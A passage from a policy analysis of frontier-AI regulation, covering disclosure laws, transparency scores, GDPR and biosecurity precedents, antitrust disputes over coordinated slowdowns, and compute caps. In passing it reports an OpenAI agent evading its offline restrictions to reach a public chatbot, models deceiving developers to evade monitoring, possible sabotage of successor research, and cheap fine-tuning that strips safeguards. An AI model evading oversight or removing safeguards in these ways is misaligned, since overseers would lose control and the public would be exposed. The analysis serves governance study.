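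Outsiders also had a source besides Anthropic's own statements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices. In November it published a study finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Researchers could not have learned this by testing a released model.

There is no evidence that the companies held back these models to avoid a rule triggered by release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's own safety standard. The companies may have unstated reasons, but ordinary research and voluntary caution explain these decisions better than regulation does.

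### Which disclosure laws reach internal use

Lawmakers can also write disclosure rules that apply before release. California's SB 53 does this most clearly among the three main laws:

| Law | Who has duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, for the largest developers |
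| EU AI Act, in force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with further duties usually above 10²⁵ FLOP | "Without undue delay" | Mostly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | 72 hours | Yes, on terms close to California's |

Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even inside the company, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher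 risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 does more for regulators than for researchers. The public has no right to see the summaries, and companies don't have to let outsiders test their models. They only have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the models they release. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of Anthropic's recent stock-market value of about $1.3 trillion, so the law relies heavily on companies' concern for their reputations.

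The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties apply only if the provider places the model on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model like Model 2, although the argument is weaker if the model helps to build products sold in Europe.

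Amendments brought New York's law close to California's. The New York law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and its shorter reporting deadline gives officials earlier warning of incidents.

An incident at OpenAI shows what companies can disclose about a model still in training. On September 20, 2026, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident within five days. SB 53 may not have required this, because it covers such an incident only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

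### Evaluators, audits and licences

Rules that require disclosure can make *V* negative. Suppose 20 companies run large training projects and only five publish anything useful about them. In response to a licensing law, 18 report their projects and two hide theirs. Regulators now know about 18 projects instead of five, although the two they cannot see may be the most dangerous.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees, including to internal models. Amodei writes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry. If evaluators can publish what they find, the public can learn about a model that nobody outside the company is allowed to use.

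Mowshowitz supports the commitment but thinks companies have not fully kept it. In his view, they give evaluators useful access, but less than employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property. A voluntary arrangement also lets the company narrow or end that access.

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to have embedded evaluators, assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Keeping a model in-house would then no longer exempt a company from outside scrutiny. Lifland and his colleagues support all of these measures, though they consider Amodei's plan too weak overall.

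The same law would let the government block internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk, which could give companies a reason to hide bad results. After seeing the government act against Fable 5 over bypassed safeguards, another developer might share such findings with fewer people, though no one has shown that any developer did so.

A company can also comply with the law without being candid. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that it will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He doubts that legally requiring risk reports would stop a reluctant company from gaming them, and he thinks embedded evaluators would only partly solve the problem. But Anthropic has continued to publish its own policy and risk reports, so in this case the legal document gave outsiders more to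 read.

### Whether companies are disclosing less

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic measurements. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each disclosed about its main model, from training data to effects on society. It was still the latest edition when Exame covered it in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

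| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Companies changed less than the fall in scores after 2024 suggests. The researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The other nine averaged about 49, so the new companies account for roughly half of the drop. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that submitted reports, which often contained previously unpublished information. In 2025 they had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

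Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published how much compute it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and the company's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

The index also gives a rough idea of how much public information would be lost if development moved from American companies to Chinese ones. The five large American companies in the middle of the ranking (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged about 39, while DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged about 30. The difference is modest, and Meta scored close to the two Chinese companies. But the index measures only public disclosure, and American regulators can demand much more information from OpenAI than from DeepSeek.

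Companies had commercial reasons for secrecy before governments regulated frontier AI. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods from its technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to reveal their training data, one of the subjects they disclose least about. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. That liability comes from copyright law and would exist without any restriction on AI.

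Efforts to prevent distillation have reduced visibility more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users to stop rivals from copying it, which also prevents outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception. ChinaTalk reports that, according to OpenAI, its own testers' success rate at recovering the hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The companies are protecting both their profits and the American lead, so even in this case it is hard to separate restriction from commercial motives.

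No published study appears to isolate the effect of restriction on what AI developers disclose. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher on disclosure than others, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of liability made companies disclose less. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

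A better study could compare companies just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million with those just below it, before and after January 2026. But very few frontier developers have revenue near that threshold, so the comparison would be weak. The third way in which *V* can arise is plausible, but no one has measured it yet.

### Use that leaves no record

When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT, each request goes to servers that the developer or one of its partners controls, and they can record the request, check it for signs of misuse and close the account. A local copy of an open-weight model runs entirely on the user's own computer and sends nothing back to the developer, who may know how often people downloaded the model but not what they did with it. If a cloud company runs the model for customers, that company may have records, but the developer does not.

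Gomes, who warns that restrictions push people towards unmonitored tools, points out that running models locally has become easy. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, and by 2025 the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million public models. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to both an open model and a closed one, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for the latter, so keeping weights private does not prevent it. But a company that offers such a service can check the training data for harmful examples, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

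How much visibility is lost this way depends on how many people a restriction drives from hosted models to local ones, which Gomes does not measure. He expects a larger share of users to stay where auditors can see them if governments also provide affordable access to monitored cloud services.

Open-weight models also let outsiders see some things better. Any researcher can, without the developer's permission, test the models, examine their internal workings and publish the results, including abilities the developer overlooked. But developers that release weights can still disclose little else, as the low scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in the index show.

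### What happened when governments restricted biology

Governments have restricted dangerous biological research for much longer than they have restricted AI, and researchers have measured some of the effects. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could serve as weapons. Laboratories had to register, and people who handled the agents had to pass background checks.

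*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) uses published papers to compare research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and more organisations worked together. Research did not concentrate in a few institutions, although some people had feared it would. But author turnover rose, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. American scientists also worked less with foreign ones on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

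This study counts against the claim that restriction makes research disappear from view. The rules raised the cost of research, but scientists kept publishing, and the government learned through registration which laboratories held dangerous agents. The government greatly increased biodefence funding at the same time, which probably hid some of the harm, and AI developers might not receive similar funding. A count of published papers also leaves out work that scientists abandoned, kept secret or moved to another country without publishing.

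The pause on funding gain-of-function research is weaker evidence. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later allowed ten of them to continue. The pause applied only to federal money, although the government asked other funders to stop voluntarily.

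No study has measured whether the pause moved any projects abroad. Some critics believe it pushed such research to China, but the best-known example, American-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, began before the pause took effect in October 2014. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, but the research still wasn't fully visible. In 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that officials had approved two bird-flu projects in 2018 without announcing it.

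The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence that secret work can continue on a large scale under a ban. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

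The Biological Weapons Convention did not turn open research into secret research. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons in secret since the 1920s, and the United States had already decided in 1969 to give up its own. The ban gave Soviet leaders another reason to hide the work and may have made other governments less suspicious. Because the convention did not provide for routine inspections, the case offers little evidence of how well a government could hide a similar programme from inspectors with a right of entry.

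## Advantages that restriction gives to the largest firms

Restrictions can strengthen the largest AI companies. These companies can more easily afford to comply, and a freeze on development preserves their lead. They may also influence who gets permission to compete with them, or agree with each other on how fast to work. Development shifts elsewhere when the companies and customers that lose out turn to suppliers that regulators cannot reach.

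### Costs that do not grow with revenue

If a rule required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on testing, documentation and lawyers, a developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of its revenue on compliance, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. The smaller company would have to raise prices, find new investors or leave the market, while the cost would barely affect the larger one.

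In practice, costs grow somewhat with size, because a large developer has more models to test. If the rule cost $1 million plus 0.1% of revenue, the small company would pay 5.1% of its revenue and the large one about 0.1%. The large company's advantage would then be roughly 50-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

Compliance is also a small part of the cost of training a frontier model. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, renting the 32,000 chips from the earlier example of a secret project would cost about $140 million over 90 days. Spending $5 million on compliance would add less than 4%. At the frontier, the price of computing keeps out far more competitors than such a rule would. The rule would do more damage to companies that build smaller models, if it covers them.

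### Who gains from a freeze

In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy argues that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

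Whether he is right depends on what the freeze covers. If every developer stops for a year, his institute will still be six months behind at the end, and the leaders will have spent another year selling the best models. If developers must stop only when they reach a fixed level of capability, the institute can match the leaders' models in six months and compete on more equal terms for the other six, though the leaders will still have more customers and data centres.

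A ceiling on capability is therefore better for competition than a blanket freeze. But the developers who catch up may include Chinese ones, in which case the ceiling would also end the American lead.

### Who decides which companies may enter

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to train or release certain models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards and reporting requirements for frontier developers, and considered requiring a licence to release frontier models and possibly to develop them. Seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations.

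Even if many groups help set the standards, officials will depend on the leading companies for advice, because few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model. An honest adviser may still recommend tests that suit the methods and equipment their company already has. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

American airlines show how far licensing can protect established companies. Before 1978, a new airline had to convince the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed its service before it could fly scheduled routes between states, and existing airlines could object. A Senate inquiry found that the board received 79 applications from would-be airlines between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certified airlines' safety both before and after Congress opened the market, and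 many new airlines passed once it was open. An AI licence should therefore protect incumbents less if it depends only on a published safety standard rather than on whether officials think the market needs another developer.

Lancieri and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments must weigh the risk that companies exploit the loosest country's rules against the risk that every country has different ones. Different rules favour large companies, which can afford lawyers in each country. A single international rule would be cheaper for small developers to follow, but a company that managed to shape it in its own favour would benefit everywhere.

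### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence from a comparable rule comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies, both small and large, collect, share and use personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French visitor, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares and ranges from 1,000 for ten equal vendors to 10,000 for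 a monopoly.

| Measure | Before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | −15% | About 0% |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | +25% | +6% |

Websites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. They may have thought large vendors had better products or posed less legal risk. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

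The study had no control group, because the GDPR also affected websites outside Europe. The one-week changes are therefore more reliable than the later ones, which other trends could have influenced. The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had little reason to keep avoiding small vendors.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger and longer-lasting effects. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, but these had accounted for only about 3% of usage.

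The number of new apps fell by 47%. In 2020 it was still only about 60,000 per quarter, compared with about 200,000 in 2016 and early 2017. The drop in new apps probably mattered more than the departures, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

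It is less certain that the GDPR caused all of this. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the GDPR had affected developers worldwide, but a different global cause could produce the same pattern. Departures jumped in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, which supports their explanation. Apps that requested sensitive data were also about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not. Fewer new apps appeared in Apple's store too, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the fall.

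### What it costs to comply with AI rules

No developer appears to have published what it spent to comply with California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. The available figures are forecasts, some from groups with an interest in the result. Even for the GDPR, Janßen and colleagues relied on a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

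In 2021, before lawmakers agreed on the final text of the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000–7,500. Together that is about 5–9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up.

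The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies, drew much more alarming conclusions from the same study. It estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, mostly because of the quality management system. Researchers who worked on the original study objected that many companies already met some of the requirements and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

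Neither estimate covers frontier training. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots how much work New York's RAISE Act, as then drafted, would require. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or about $210,000 to $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a disclosure law may cost far less than the $5 million in the example. Rules that require expensive security or months of outside testing could cost much more.

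### The antitrust dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei published his essay on pacing on September 12, 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed with it the same day. Smaller companies then objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told NPR that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, money and distribution. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, urged skepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

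Cohere and Perplexity compete with the companies they criticised, but Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has no such obvious interest. He warned that a freeze could shut out smaller competitors and force them to sell to an incumbent or close.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) and don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

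US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by weighing their benefits and harms. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to prevent dangerous work. The court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the subscribers make much the same argument as the court.

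Agreements about the pace of research can make products less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Lawmakers have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS).

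Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

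Kanter's answer covers some kinds of cooperation better than others. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. AI companies could make the same case for warning each other about a way to bypass safeguards. An agreement on when to train or release the next model is harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy. Existing legal protections for joint research cover such agreements only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An exemption broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown could also help the leaders hold back competitors, as Ferguson fears.

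The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not simply reach similar decisions. In October they opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to use arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether a slowdown agreement existed or was illegal.

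If the subscribers win, companies could still slow down alone, but in a July statement that the lawsuit cites, senior AI employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to do so. A law that required every large developer to slow down would avoid both problems, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private deal.

### Thresholds that exempt small developers

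Lawmakers can spare small companies by applying a rule only to companies above a certain size. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If those duties cost $5 million, a company with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would bear the largest burden, about 1% of its revenue. In general, the largest share of revenue that a fixed cost can take is that cost divided by the revenue threshold.

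Companies may try to stay below a threshold. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many companies just below that size. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which makes it harder to stay below its revenue threshold by splitting up a company.

A revenue threshold also misses developers that have money but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a large enough model, SB 53 would impose its basic duties but not its rules on internal use.

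Compute thresholds miss capable models trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek still reported test results close to those of leading American models. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

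The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less, as in the experiment that cost under $0.20. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such changes would impose on small developers the burden it was meant to prevent.

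### Whether fewer developers are easier to watch

A concentrated industry is easier to inspect. An agency with 60 specialists could place 12 in each of five companies, but only two in each of 30. With fewer companies, it could also learn each one's systems in more detail. If weak developers leave the market and nobody replaces them, *V* may become negative.

But concentration reduces the number of people who can check the leading companies' work. In the dispute over Fable 5, researchers at Amazon, not government inspectors, bypassed the model's safeguards. If only a few companies have the skills and computing power to test a frontier model, they may be less willing to expose each other's failures, especially if they are also negotiating a common pace of development.

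Companies that cannot afford to train their own models may build on open-weight ones instead, including the Chinese models already popular on OpenRouter. Customers may also switch to these models if a freeze keeps American ones from improving. Regulators would then be inspecting five companies closely while knowing little about a growing number of users.

After the GDPR, websites moved towards Google rather than obscure suppliers, which suggests that a shift to less visible actors is not inevitable. But the GDPR made websites liable for how they handled data. Customers who share responsibility for an AI system have a similar reason to choose an established provider. If a law makes only the developer responsible, customers can more easily switch to a model whose developer the law can't reach.

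Concentration can also weaken a regulator's power over the companies that remain. The regulator depends on them for information and may recruit from them, and other parts of the government may use their products. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could switch to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese model until it returned. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, customers would have had no alternative, and officials would have had a strong reason not to issue the order.

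## Restrictions designed to displace less, and managed diffusion

A restriction displaces less activity when people have few other ways to get what it takes away. Governments can therefore control an input that few companies make, along with its likely substitutes. They can also offer supervised access to people the restriction excludes, or persuade the countries that would otherwise take over the work to join the restriction. Managed diffusion instead assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, and that governments should therefore shape how they spread and prepare for it.

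### Inputs with few suppliers, and their substitutes

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the concentrated supply of AI chips a significant source of leverage for governments, but someone still has to track the chips after the sale. In 2024 researchers from OpenAI and several universities proposed a global registry that would give each AI chip a unique identifier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. With one, Nvidia's auditors could have checked which of Megaspeed's chips were missing, not just how many. The researchers also discussed "kill switches" to turn off misused chips remotely, but a criminal who gained control of one could shut down lawful users. Their proposals do little about dangerous models that don't need much compute, such as protein-folding models that could help someone make a pathogen.

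Restricting substitutes all at once blocks the easiest ways around a restriction. The United States restricted them one at a time, which gave Chinese companies four years to rent what they could not buy.

Extending restrictions to substitutes often requires help from allies, who may act later. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules on chipmaking equipment in 2023, months after the United States did. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024. Many of those machines were older models that the rules still allowed, but the surge shows how much buyers can stockpile while governments negotiate. Wider restrictions also give the target country a reason to build every part of the supply chain itself.

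### Supervised access for those refused free access

A government can deny people a product but let them use it under supervision, for example through a cloud service that checks their identity and keeps records. Gomes expects bans to push people towards unmonitored tools. He thinks affordable supervised access would keep more people on services that can be monitored, though those who want to avoid oversight would still leave. He would rather allow open-weight models but require chips that record how people use them, so that the models can spread while some oversight remains.

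He argues for this ranking but does not measure it. Supervised access should lower the leakage rate (*L*), but it may raise relative hazard (*r*), because the people who refuse supervision are probably more dangerous than average. Suppose a restriction displaces 30% of the activity with *r* = 2, and supervised access cuts that to 10% with *r* = 5. Displacement falls by two thirds, but the displaced harm falls only from 60% to 50% of the gross benefit.

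Many countries would need foreign help to offer such a service. Gomes cites research that found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips used for AI. He suggests that development banks pay for pilot projects in health care, farming and education, and that regional bodies check compliance so that wealthy countries don't control the whole system.

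The United States has tried a version of this for other technologies. Since 2007, its Validated End User programme has let pre-approved companies, initially in China, receive certain sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this status from the Chinese factories of two South Korean chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix. Customers who expect to lose supervised access still have a reason to look for a substitute, and the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 gave customers the same reason. The customers' government can also refuse the offer, as Beijing did when it discouraged companies from buying licensed H200 chips.

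### Cloud providers as monitors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving companies that provide computing power some of the duties banks have in preventing money laundering. Providers would verify who their customers are, record how much computing power they use, check whether large projects comply with the law and, in some cases, cut off those that don't. They would also protect customers' models from theft.

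Providers already have billing records and basic data on how their hardware runs. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a model, and to estimate how much compute it consumed. Providers can't tell from this information what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Customers might one day use protected areas of a chip to prove such facts without showing their code, but this needs further research.

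A 2023 executive order began to create such a system in the United States. Under it, the government was to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the ownership checks in the November 2026 rule revive part of the idea for Chinese customers.

This approach has two main weaknesses. Many leading developers run their own data centres or work closely with a provider that has a financial stake in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon does in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing. Customers could also move to providers in countries without such duties, so the scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Even then, someone would have to check the providers. Megaspeed, which US officials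 suspected of diverting chips, was itself a cloud company.

### Caps on research compute, waiting periods and release delays

Governments can also slow AI development without stopping it. A research-compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model in AI research for a set time. A release delay makes customers wait longer for a new model but lets the company's own staff use it.

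In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that a company can use for capabilities research at about 15%. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, it would move most of the research compute to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

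A delay of a year is plausible because, if a company's research compute quadruples every year, cutting it from 64% to 15% of the total returns it to about its level a year earlier. But compute then continues to grow from that lower level, so the cap causes a one-time delay unless governments tighten it. A lasting slowdown would require compute to grow more slowly. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. That model rules out the possibility that AI improves its own software ever faster without extra chips, which is one of the outcomes supporters of a cap fear most.

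Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, only for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. An agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much longer one, under which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also delay when a model is capable enough to sabotage research on its successor.

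The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on research compute | About a year | Intelligence explosion |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
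| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. His figures for waiting periods and the training delay are medians of wide ranges. All the estimates in the table come from one group, which favours a slowdown, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

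The six-week delay has so little effect because research continues during it. Anthropic postponed its next big training run, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at the company continued and will make up for some of the lost time. The run can then start with better methods. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic also used the time to improve security and move engineers from capabilities work to safety, which a measure of delay doesn't capture.

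elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post under their forum usernames, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more benefits in the long run.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, supports laws against handing control of AI research to AI but opposes broad limits on using AI in that research. Developers have long used AI to improve AI, and the essay warns that rules against the practice could sacrifice economic growth and national security to prevent a much narrower danger. Amodei also distinguishes routine uses, such as filtering data, from a model that builds its successor without human involvement. A waiting period would need a rule for telling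 the two apart.

### Which measures slow followers

Like any slowdown by the leader, research caps and waiting periods also slow followers, because they have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Release delays slow followers too, but a spy could still steal a model that the company is using internally.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a research cap raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company could then sell far more of its models' output. As a side effect, distillers could also buy more of it unless the company's defences work.

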